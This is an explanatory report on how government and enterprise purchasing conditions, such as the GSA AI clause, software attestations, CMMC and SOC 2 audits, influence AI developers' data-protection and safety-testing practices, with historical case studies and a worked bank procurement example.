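# How Enterprise and Government Purchasing Requirements Shape AI Developers' Security and Safety Practices

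## How a buyer's requirement can change a developer's practices

Companies and governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) services negotiate the price and set conditions on the supplier. A bank may send a questionnaire about how the supplier protects data. A software company may want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. US federal agencies look for authorization under FedRAMP, the government programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central buying, has also had a contract clause written for AI.

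To win a buyer's business, a developer must meet the buyer's conditions, which sometimes means changing how it works. The change may affect only the product the buyer pays for, or it may extend to the developer's process commitments, meaning its promises about how it builds, tests, secures or governs its models. This difference matters more in the United States because the government has chosen not to license AI models. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that an executive order that year set up a testing scheme for the most capable models and expressly left it voluntary. She argues that federal buying could still make the scheme compulsory for any developer that wants to sell to the government.

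### Who buys, and where a condition can enter

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The money came from subscriptions and from metered use, where customers pay for the amount of text a model handles. Amazon and Google resell the models through their cloud marketplaces, so a hospital or an insurer may use Claude but have a contract only with its cloud provider. In the federal market, too, integrators (firms that assemble systems for a client), cloud platforms and resellers often stand between the agency and the developer.

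Public buyers vary widely in size. The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, including $3.3 billion for AI in 2022 (Schoemaker, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, 2024). The median state AI contract in a 2023 collection of more than 600 was worth about $1 million (Federation of American Scientists, *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, 2026).

A purchase under formal rules has four steps, and a buyer can set a condition at any of them. First, the buyer decides whose offers to consider. Here it can set a minimum condition, which every bidder must meet. The Pentagon, for example, can restrict a contract to firms that hold a given level of its cybersecurity certification. Next, the buyer scores the offers. Here it can give an evaluation advantage, which improves a bidder's score but isn't required. For example, an agency can give a higher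 technical rating to a developer that let the government test its model. Tillipman thinks an evaluation advantage is often more powerful than a minimum condition at first, because bidders adapt to it before anyone has announced a mandate. An advantage can also become a minimum condition, as FedRAMP did.

Three words recur in the contract terms. A flow-down is a term that requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. For example, if an integrator sells an agency a chatbot under the GSA clause, and a developer runs the model that processes the agency's data, the integrator must write the clause into its contract with that developer. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets a requirement, and a false one may carry legal liability. GSA's contractors collect attestations from their subcontractors to show compliance. Scope means the products, systems and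 activities that an audit, authorization or clause covers. According to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers AI systems that the government buys and supplies with its data, but does not apply when a contractor only uses AI internally.

A buyer's requirements can flow down to suppliers even when no contract term orders it. A firm that sells to the US government certifies that it meets the contract. Under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money, the firm can be liable if a material certification turns out to be untrue. When a supplier's failure could make a certification untrue, the firm has good reason to hold the supplier to the same requirements. Tillipman observes that a developer can therefore face government requirements without signing a government contract.

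Renewal, the last step, is easy to overlook. Some state AI contracts run for a decade or more, so a buyer that omits a requirement may wait years for another chance to add it. An agency can also acquire AI without a new purchase, by renewing a broader technology contract that now includes AI features. State buyers have mostly missed these chances. In the contracts the Federation of American Scientists analysed from California, Florida and Utah, 77 per cent of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency, 3.0 per cent with cybersecurity and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability.

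### What a buyer can ask about

Conditions on AI suppliers concern three different matters, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

Some conditions concern how the product performs for the buyer, such as whether it is accurate, how often it fails, and what it will refuse. For example, the GSA clause requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make its language model answer factual questions accurately and express uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

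Other conditions cover how the supplier protects the buyer's data. Buyers want to know where and for how long the supplier stores the data, who can read it, and whether the supplier trains models on it.

The remaining conditions are about how the supplier develops and tests its models. The most demanding would require frontier safety testing, which checks a highly capable model for severe risks such as loss of control or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A buyer might also ask for a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy for running such tests and for what it will do at set levels of risk. These conditions also include protecting the model itself from theft, since a supplier can keep a customer's files safe and still have its model stolen.

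These categories sometimes overlap. The GSA clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to tell the government of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. That is a condition on the product, but the contractor can meet it only by tracking what the developer does to the model. Still, most of the confusion about purchasing and AI safety comes from mistaking answers about data for answers about testing.

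The same wording can bite hard in one contract and do nothing in another. Five questions get at the reason:

- What does the buyer ask for?
- On what evidence does the buyer accept that the supplier has done it?
- Who checks?
- What is in scope?
- What happens on failure?

Whether a requirement changes practices depends heavily on evidence and checking. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 US defence suppliers, all subject to the Pentagon's written cybersecurity rules, in which 70 per cent assessed themselves as compliant but only 13 per cent met the minimum. Buyers still accept attestations largely because checking is expensive. In a draft rule, the Pentagon estimated that self-assessment would cost a company about $14,300 a year, and outside assessment with certification about $37,000. Requirements also differ in what happens after a failure. GSA's contractors must report a material violation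 within 72 hours, and the government may suspend its use of the model at any time, but a questionnaire that nobody reads after the contract is signed has no such consequences.

### When a supplier complies

A supplier facing a new condition can refuse it, meet it for the buyers who ask, or meet it everywhere. Three yearly amounts give a first estimate of which it will choose. P is the profit the supplier would lose by refusing. S is the cost of a separate offering, a version of the product that meets some buyers' requirements while the rest of the company's practices stay the same. W is the cost of meeting the condition across the whole company.

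The supplier complies if P is greater than the smaller of S and W. It changes company-wide only if W is no greater than S or if a separate offering is impossible. If a separate offering is impossible, P has to exceed W. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Supplier | P | S | W | What it does | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to organisations | 200 | 30 | 80 | Builds a separate offering | 170 |
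| The same supplier, no separate offering possible | 200 | none | 80 | Changes the whole company | 120 |
| Sells mainly to consumers | 5 | 30 | 80 | Refuses | −25 |

The supplier in the top row earns $170 million more by complying than by refusing, and its other customers see no change because it complies through a separate offering. Without a separate offering, it would still gain $120 million by complying, so the same buyers would change the practice for all its customers. The consumer developer loses by complying either way, so it would refuse however firmly its buyers worded the requirement.

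Suppose P in the middle row were $50 million. A supplier that could create a separate offering would comply and keep $20 million, but one that could not would refuse, because it would have to spend $80 million to save $50 million. So a condition that a supplier cannot confine to one product spreads further when the supplier meets it, but more buyers have to require it before the supplier will comply.

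How P adds up across buyers therefore matters. Ten buyers with different demands may each be too small to change a developer's practices, but their business counts together if they all make the same demand. Cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can adopt, combines buyers in this way. So does flow-down, because a reseller that passes on its customers' terms brings all of those customers' business to bear at once. Governments also write rules, so a developer may include in P the harm from a dispute with a government buyer, beyond the loss of the contract.

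W is a net figure, so it falls, and may drop below S, if a change pleases other customers or saves the developer from running two product lines. Tillipman says this happened with Section 508, the US law on buying accessible technology, when vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. Schoemaker says more generally that suppliers "often" carry federal requirements over to their commercial business, but gives no figure.

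### What stays in one product and what does not

A supplier can usually confine data protection conditions to one customer by storing that customer's data on separate servers, under separate keys, and deleting it on a separate schedule. The law tends to confine these conditions too. In the summer of 2026, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote to GSA that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Will reports that GSA's final clause passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If an integrator runs a developer's model on the integrator's own machines and sends nothing back, those requirements do not reach the developer.

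On 9 June 2026, under the terms in its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days on every platform. It did this for safety, because some misuse shows up only across many requests and a monitoring system needs stored traffic to find it. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the supplier does not store their traffic. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the models hard to use on the new terms.

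In September Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which the company designed with more than 100 customers. Each customer can keep the stored traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the traffic for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff review what the systems find. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can return to zero data retention, but the filters that act on each request stay on, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

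This is a separate offering in the strict sense, since large buyers got new terms while consumers kept the old ones. The buyers' wish for data protection also conflicted with the developer's safety monitoring, so a demanding buyer does not necessarily make a model safer. By Anthropic's reasoning, nobody can look for patterns over time in the traffic of a customer on the temporary terms.

Testing before release is harder to confine to one customer. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and goes to organisations the company has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls them "the same underlying model". For the previous release, Anthropic published one system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, to cover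 both versions. Based on the tests in that *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. That judgement applies to every customer, so if a bank had required the tests in its contract, Anthropic could not have run them for the bank alone.

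The hypothesis is that buyers' conditions on data protection will mostly affect the products those buyers use, while a condition on testing before release would reach all of a developer's customers, if buyers made it and had enough money behind it. This applies to the testing but not necessarily to the safeguards that follow from it, because a developer can vary those by customer on a single tested model, as with Fable and Mythos. The effect also would not extend to other developers, since a consumer company with $5 million at stake can ignore a condition that its competitor has met.

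Several findings would count against this hypothesis. A developer might test only the version it sells to a government and release the general version without that test. Data-protection conditions might have changed consumer products too, in which case their effects are less confined than the hypothesis predicts. Buyers with a lot of money at stake might have asked for testing and received a system card that the developer would have published anyway. If developers with hardly any business or government customers run the same tests as the rest, or if the tests began before any buyer asked for them, something other than purchasing is behind the testing.

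## Earlier government purchasing rules and what they did to suppliers

Long before they bought AI, American governments used their purchasing to try to change how suppliers treated everyone else. Four of these attempts are similar enough to the AI case to learn from: a federal law on accessible technology, city rules on green buildings, a signed promise about secure software, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification. The accessibility law and the building rules seem to have spread to private buyers. The two cybersecurity rules look more like what a cautious AI buyer would ask for, but in 2026 the federal government withdrew one and suspended the most demanding part of the other.

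### Accessible technology

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. A vendor that wants federal business has to document how well its product conforms. According to Tillipman, other public bodies and private companies began to ask for that document as a credential. Vendors also stopped keeping separate federal and commercial versions (see the previous section).

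If she is right, a rule that Congress set only for federal purchases also changed what everybody else could buy. But it is unclear how much of the change the rule caused, because she doesn't say how many private buyers asked for the document or when they started. Those buyers may have had their own reasons to want accessible products, such as legal duties to disabled employees and customers. The federal rule probably made it easier for them to ask, since the paperwork already existed and a vendor could show it to a second buyer at almost no cost.

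Vendors document their own conformance with Section 508, so the rule spread a common form of self-reporting with no outside check. Section 508 is more durable than most purchasing rules because it is a statute, which only Congress can repeal.

### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) provides the quantitative evidence that is missing for Section 508, though it concerns buildings rather than information technology. It studies LEED, a rating scheme in which the nonprofit US Green Building Council awards points for a building's environmental features and certifies the building at one of four levels. By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted a green building policy. Most of these policies set a standard for the city's own new buildings, nearly always LEED, and did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private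 developers in those cities registered more of their buildings for LEED anyway.

Cities that adopt these policies are larger, richer and greener to begin with, so comparing them directly with other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted 735 California cities, observed from 2001 to 2008, into groups by population and by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, a proxy for environmental preferences. They kept only the groups that contained cities both with and without a policy, which left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. These two sets no longer differed significantly in income, education or solar installations, none of which had been used in the matching. Simcoe and Toffel also studied 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city that did. They compared these with a separate set of 291 matched cities.

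| Cities | Extra private LEED registrations per year of policy | Extra accredited professionals per year of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 26 with a policy | 2.1 (30%) | 9.2 (22%) |
| 80 next to a city with a policy | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The accredited professionals are architects, engineers, contractors and others who have passed an exam on LEED. The policies added only about 0.56 registrations a year for the cities' own buildings, so each extra public registration came with nearly four private ones.

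The result is good evidence but not conclusive. The 22 per cent rise in professionals is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Simcoe and Toffel followed each city over time, which removes fixed differences between cities, the gains in the 26 cities were positive but no longer significant. The gains in the neighbouring cities remained significant. However, professionals there were already seeking accreditation faster than their matched counterparts before the nearby policy took effect, perhaps because people were discussing the policy.

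Simcoe and Toffel then examined why private developers responded. The explanation left after their tests was that the policies broke a deadlock in which developers wouldn't build to LEED without architects who knew it, and architects wouldn't learn it without developers who wanted it. A city that promised to build to LEED gave architects a sure customer. The results didn't fit two other explanations. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, and they didn't. If they had worked by letting existing suppliers cut their prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where competition is weak, but it was, if anything, larger in big ones.

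Two further estimates fit this account. To isolate the effect of professionals on developers, Simcoe and Toffel used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which could plausibly influence local developers only through the regional supply of architects and contractors. They estimated that a 2.7-fold rise in nearby accredited professionals led to about 0.56 more private registrations in a city by 2008. They also estimated that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

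By analogy, a public buyer that required outside testing of AI models might do some good even with a small budget, because testing firms would have a guaranteed first customer. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where government buys a small share, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. In construction, government is a very large customer, LEED was just becoming the leading standard, and earlier research had found that certified buildings earned rents three to five per cent higher. Of these conditions, the only one that frontier safety testing clearly shares is a standard that is not yet settled. Simcoe and Toffel also counted registrations rather than measuring energy use, so their result shows that certification spread but not how much the buildings improved.

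### A signed promise about secure software

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, shifted the focus of federal purchasing towards how suppliers work. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to describe secure ways of developing software. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs policy across federal agencies, then issued *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), known as M-22-18. This memorandum allowed agencies to use outside software only if its producer attested to following the NIST practices.

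The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the form. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign a statement that the company consistently did four things:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments, with separation between them, monitoring of access, multi-factor authentication and a response to incidents.
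- It made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
- It kept records of where its own code and outside components came from, as far as feasible.
- It checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a process for dealing with them, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

The signer committed only to a process, not to any level of security in the finished product. A company could sign for one product or for the whole firm, and OMB preferred the latter. The signature also covered future versions until the company told agencies that its practices had changed.

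A company that couldn't sign could instead name the practices it did not follow, describe what it did in their place, and submit a plan for adopting them. If the agency found this satisfactory, it could keep using the software while it asked OMB for an extension.

OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) exempted free, publicly available software such as web browsers, even though agencies depend on browsers. OMB reasoned that users of free products "have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer". Most people who use a free chatbot can't negotiate either. OMB also let agencies skip the makers of components inside a larger product because the producer of the finished product was responsible for those components, so the requirements did not flow down to component makers.

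OMB set the mandate's first deadline for June 2023, but two days before that deadline, the update postponed the collection of attestations until after OMB had approved CISA's form. According to a NASA notice to suppliers, *Update to Jan 2023 Supplier Documentation Requirements for Software Producers*, OMB approved the form on 8 March 2024, which made attestations due on 8 June for critical software and 8 September for all other software.

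Suppliers faced little checking throughout. Agencies could demand an outside assessment of critical software, but otherwise a supplier's signature was enough. The public had no general way to look up who had signed, because CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts*, which holds the forms online, is closed to outsiders. The Department of Transportation told its suppliers to email their forms instead of using the repository.

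In January 2025, four days before he left office, President Biden tried to repair this with Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). The order acknowledged that some companies promised good security practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order, CISA would have checked every form for completeness and tested a sample against technical evidence. The National Cyber Director would then have published the results with the companies' names, and could have referred failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed the plan by executive order in June 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Three changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, were still pending, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* to Trump's order, so the requirement still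 rested on memoranda four years after the original order.

OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, cancelled the policy on 23 January 2026, a little over 16 months after the last deadline. OMB director Russell Vought wrote that the policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and ask for a list of the components in a product, but each now decides for itself whether to do so.

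*Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, which Lipner wrote for the software security industry group SAFECode, gives some reason to doubt OMB's complaint about burden. Lipner did not find the attestation "especially burdensome", and his main criticism had been that it covered only part of NIST's framework. He thought any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. If so, W, the cost of complying across the whole company, was close to zero for those organisations because the rule changed little about what they did.

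Its effect on less careful companies is harder to judge. A survey in DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* found that 65 per cent of respondents had never heard of Executive Order 14028. This is weak evidence, since people who don't sell to the government have little reason to know about the order and could follow NIST's practices without having heard of it. Still, more respondents would probably have known about the order if it were becoming a market standard.

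Lipner worries that, after the withdrawal, agencies will write their own requirements. Under the mandate, a vendor could prepare once for the entire federal government. With separate requirements, it would have to prepare many times and spend effort on paperwork instead of on the software. The government would also lose the bargaining power it had when all agencies asked for the same thing.

### Liability for a false signature

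While the attestation was compulsory, enforcement relied largely on the law against false statements rather than on inspections. CISA's form warned signers that wilfully false information could be a crime. A false statement about cybersecurity can also lead to a civil case under the False Claims Act. The statement must be material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay, and the company must have known it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

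An attestation under this law has more force than a public pledge. A developer that falsely certifies that it tests every model for severe risks, in order to win or keep a federal contract, could be liable, whereas one that announces the tests on its website and then skips them has made no claim on federal money. Moving an AI safety commitment from a website to a contract file may therefore matter more than any change in its wording.

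Liability for false attestations is a poor substitute for inspection. It covers only people who lie or don't care whether their statements are true, and many wrong attestations are probably honest mistakes. Usually only insiders can discover that an attestation is false. The wording can also protect the signer. CISA's form asked executives to attest only "to the best of my knowledge", and it is hard to disprove that a company made a "good-faith effort" to secure its supply of code.

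### The Pentagon's certification

The Pentagon has the clearest evidence of how inaccurate suppliers' descriptions of their own security can be. Its first cybersecurity rules only asked suppliers to attest that they were secure. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found many required controls missing, including some of the most basic. The survey of defence suppliers in the previous section suggests that the nine were not unusual.

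After the audit, the Pentagon graded its confidence in each supplier. A self-assessment earned low confidence, a review of the supplier's security plans and an interview earned medium, and an on-site inspection earned high. The Pentagon also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an inspection before they could bid. Suppliers and some agencies objected to the bureaucracy and the use of outside auditors. In response, the Pentagon revised the plan, cutting the number of suppliers subject to an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The reduced scheme would still have cost about $4 billion a year, plus $10 million for the Pentagon, excluding the cost of installing the security controls.

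The Pentagon introduced the revised programme in phases. Phase 1 lets it require self-assessments. Phase 2 would have made independent assessments obligatory for many contractors from 10 November 2026 (Alspach, *CMMC*, 2026). On 13 July the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, kept the self-assessments and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work. A small supplier that refuses the condition loses the customer, and the Pentagon decided that it could not do without that many suppliers.

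Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must still follow NIST's security requirements for it, but the suspension removed the outside check on whether they do. The pause was still in force on 31 August, when SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) appeared. Seven years after the audit that prompted CMMC, the programme was again relying mostly on self-assessment.

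MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by the security firm Redspin in which most respondents either had the Level 2 certification or were still working towards it. Cybersecurity spending had largely stayed the same, possibly because contractors expect the requirement to return. Studies by Kiteworks and CyberSheath were less encouraging. Kovacs (2026) reported on them in August under the headline *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, which describes the same gap that the 2019 auditors found. All three firms sell security or compliance services to contractors, so they have an interest in showing that the programme is alive and that contractors need help with it.

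CMMC seems less likely to spread into commercial work. Its revised audits apply to systems that hold particular kinds of government information, so a supplier can confine the certification to a separate network, as it can with other conditions on data.

### Do federal purchasing rules become market standards?

Tillipman argues that federal risk frameworks tend to become conditions of doing business and that they "outlast the administrations that create them". Her examples are FedRAMP, which grew from OMB guidance into a statute, and CMMC, whose outside assessments the Pentagon suspended less than three weeks after her article appeared. Schoemaker, writing in 2024, repeats a stronger claim, that the government's buying power made its cybersecurity framework the "de facto standard" worldwide.

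CMMC partly supports Tillipman's argument. The Pentagon began the program in 2019, under President Trump, and has kept it through two changes of party in the White House. But the outside audit that made CMMC different from what came before is not yet a general requirement. The software attestation is clearer evidence against her argument, because it was never added to the acquisition regulation and the next administration cancelled it with a letter.

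The legal form of a rule probably explains some of this. Section 508 and FedRAMP rest on statutes and CMMC rests on a regulation, but the attestation rested on memoranda that any later OMB director could withdraw. An AI purchasing rule that rests on an executive order and agency guidance is just as easy to undo.

A rule's written standard is more likely to last than the checks on whether suppliers follow it. In both cybersecurity cases, NIST's written standard survived. Contractors must still follow it, and Lipner notes that a Pentagon guidebook has adopted the secure development framework behind the attestation. A company can copy a published standard for free, whether or not it sells to the government, which may be all that "de facto standard" means here. Checks cost money every year, and the suppliers who would pay for them lobby against them.

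LEED is the counterexample, because it kept its outside certification as it spread. Private building developers paid for that check themselves, spending about $30,000 on design and documentation for a typical project, and could expect higher rents in return. A defence supplier that pays for a CMMC audit mostly just keeps an existing customer. An outside check on AI developers could spread as LEED did only if it won them business from private customers, which depends on what those customers ask for.

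## SOC 2 reports and vendor security questionnaires

Private companies that buy software already demand an outside check on their suppliers, usually an accountant's SOC 2 report, which the suppliers pay for. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, writes from experience as a SOC 2 auditor that buyers ask most online software companies and data centres for the report during the sales process. AI developers received the same request when they began selling to these buyers.

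### What the accountant examines

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these audits. Auditors work from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which has five categories:

- Security means protecting information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
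- Availability means that customers can reach the system as the company promised, though the AICPA sets no minimum level.
- Processing integrity means that the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation.
- Confidentiality means protecting information that the company has agreed to restrict, such as a customer's trade secrets.
- Privacy means handling personal information properly, from notice and consent to deletion.

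*The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained* (Falk, 2023) notes that security is the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report. The AICPA built the other four categories on top of it, so all five include the "common criteria", which range from the board's oversight of security to passwords and software changes. An auditor needs only these criteria to give an opinion on security, and adds a further set for each of the other categories.

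The SOC 2 criteria are general, and each company writes its own specific controls. Most companies keep their reports confidential, but METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is public. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, often before their release, so developers trust it with confidential information. One criterion is that a company "demonstrates a commitment to integrity and ethical values". METR's controls for it include background checks, a code of conduct that new staff must acknowledge, confidentiality agreements and yearly performance reviews. Another company could list different controls and still satisfy its auditor. The AICPA suggests "points of focus" for each criterion, but auditors don't have to check that a company has covered them all.

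Auditors also measure a company against its own promises. The AICPA's text bases the objectives in a SOC 2 audit on the company's commitments to customers, in contracts or public statements, and on the requirements of the system. Two suppliers with equally clean opinions may therefore have promised quite different things.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, and lists the tests and results. METR's report is a type 1, as of 1 August 2025. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". METR's rules, for instance, give it three days to remove a departing employee's access. A type 1 auditor considers whether that rule is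 sensible, while a type 2 auditor would normally also pick some departures and check the dates.

The company also decides which systems the report covers. METR's report covers the platform on which it runs its evaluations, but excludes "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts", where staff try things out, and the Amazon data centres that host the platform. The auditor assumed that Amazon properly secures those buildings, and METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report each year, so a customer relying on METR's report also relies on an audit of Amazon.

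A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion, which can be favourable, favourable with exceptions, or adverse. Companies often call this a certification, but there is no certificate or pass mark. The opinion doesn't establish that the company obeys the law, since auditors generally don't use the SOC 2 criteria to report on legal compliance. It also doesn't cover the future, and METR's auditor warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change. None of the five categories concerns whether an AI model is dangerous. The closest they come is model theft, which falls under security if the company includes the model's storage within the boundary of the audited system.

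### Questionnaires

A buyer usually asks the vendor to complete a security questionnaire before or alongside the SOC 2 report. Many large buyers write their own, but three shared questionnaires are common.

Shared Assessments, a membership organisation that grew out of work by big US banks and accounting firms, sells the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire. It covers a supplier's whole operation, including business continuity and the supplier's own suppliers, and has a shorter version for lower-risk purchases. Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), which a vendor can complete once and share with many campuses.

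The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), a set of yes/no questions about the controls in a cloud service. Suppliers can post their answers on the Alliance's public registry, so a buyer may not need to send them a questionnaire. OpenAI's answers have been there since April 2024 (Cloud Security Alliance, *OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, 2024), and xAI joined the registry in January 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, *Listings for xAI*, 2026).

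Both listings are self-assessments. A supplier that reviews staff access weekly and one that reviews it yearly can both truthfully answer yes to a question about access reviews, unless the buyer asks how often. Some US defence suppliers overrated their compliance when assessing themselves (see the first section). This is largely why buyers also want an accountant's report.

Like the withdrawn federal software attestation, shared questionnaires and SOC 2 let a supplier prepare once for many buyers. They also give buyers such as a bank and a hospital the combined influence of a single large customer, even if they never coordinate.

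### A bank buys access to a model

Suppose a mid-sized US bank wants to use an OpenAI model to summarise customer complaints. Its software would send each complaint to OpenAI through an application programming interface (API). In 2023, US bank regulators told banks to check suppliers before signing and to keep monitoring them afterwards, taking the most care over critical services. Complaints contain names and account details, so the bank's risk team would probably rate this purchase as sensitive.

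The buyer's team starts with OpenAI's answers on the public registry, then sends a SIG questionnaire or its own questions to fill any gaps. It may ask where OpenAI stores data or which other companies handle it. Then it requests the SOC 2 report, which customers with an account can read on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. The portal displays the logos of Morgan Stanley and PwC among OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI has gone through this kind of review with financial firms before.

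A careful reader at the bank first checks whether the report's scope includes the API, then what period the report covers. The reader next looks at the auditor's name, the exceptions found in testing, and the list of things the auditor assumed others would do. Some of those may fall to the bank. If an employee leaves the bank's API key (the password its software uses) on a public website, OpenAI's controls won't help much.

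OpenAI's 2025 SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025, and the next one covers July 2025 to June 2026, because OpenAI moved from six-month to twelve-month audits. A longer period is better evidence that the controls work, but a bank that reviewed OpenAI in June 2026 had to rely on tests that ended almost a year earlier. Suppliers usually fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which their management states that nothing important has changed.

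If the report satisfies the risk team, the lawyers take over, and three subjects matter most to them.

The bank wants to know whether OpenAI will train models on complaints from the bank's customers. OpenAI promises on its *Security & privacy* page that it doesn't train on an organisation's data by default. xAI makes a similar promise for its API on its *Security* page, unless the customer gives explicit permission. The bank's main job is to write the default into the contract, so that OpenAI can't change it just by updating the web page.

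Retention is harder, because developers want to keep some traffic to look for misuse. xAI stores API requests and responses for 30 days before deleting them. OpenAI has long offered "zero data retention" on request. Durner's *OpenAI Launch* quotes the early terms of that offer, which let OpenAI keep running an approved customer's traffic through its safety classifiers, which automatically filter for misuse. In August 2026 OpenAI added a system that gives eligible API customers stronger assurances on retention, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. Anthropic had to redesign its retention rule after customers objected.

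The last subject is notice of security incidents. A rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2021 gives a bank 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious computer-security incident, so banks want their suppliers to report quickly. Developers tend to put their notification terms in a data protection addendum, a separate document attached to the contract. xAI's security page, which now uses the name SpaceXSI, refers customers to the addendum but gives no deadline. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page also offers an addendum, along with a choice of where to store data. Very large banks can negotiate these terms, while mid-sized ones mostly choose among the options offered.

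The bank may also use OpenAI's models without contracting with OpenAI, because other suppliers build them into their products. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, gives its customers access to OpenAI's report through Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page. Customers must first agree to keep the report confidential and to use it only for evaluating OpenAI's services. Buyers' demand for evidence thus reaches OpenAI through its business customers, which can share the existing report without any buyer asking OpenAI for a new audit.

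After signing the contract, the bank asks for a new report each year. Nothing in this purchase so far has required OpenAI to explain how it tests models for severe risks, although some buyers now add AI-specific questions.

### Which developers hold a report

Five of the six developers in the table hold a SOC 2 report that covers at least some of their AI products. Meta, the sixth, has no publicly known report of this kind.

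| Developer | SOC 2 report | AI products covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2 | API, Codex, Presence and five versions of ChatGPT for organisations | API opened in 2020; OpenAI advertised SOC 2 compliance when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 | Commercial products, including Claude for Enterprise and the API | API on sale since 2023; date of first report not public |
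| Google | Type 2 | AI services in Google Cloud; Gemini in Workspace | Google Cloud had reports years before it sold generative AI |
| xAI | Type 2 | API and business versions of Grok; full scope confidential | API on sale since late 2024; compliance advertised when Grok Business launched in December 2025 |
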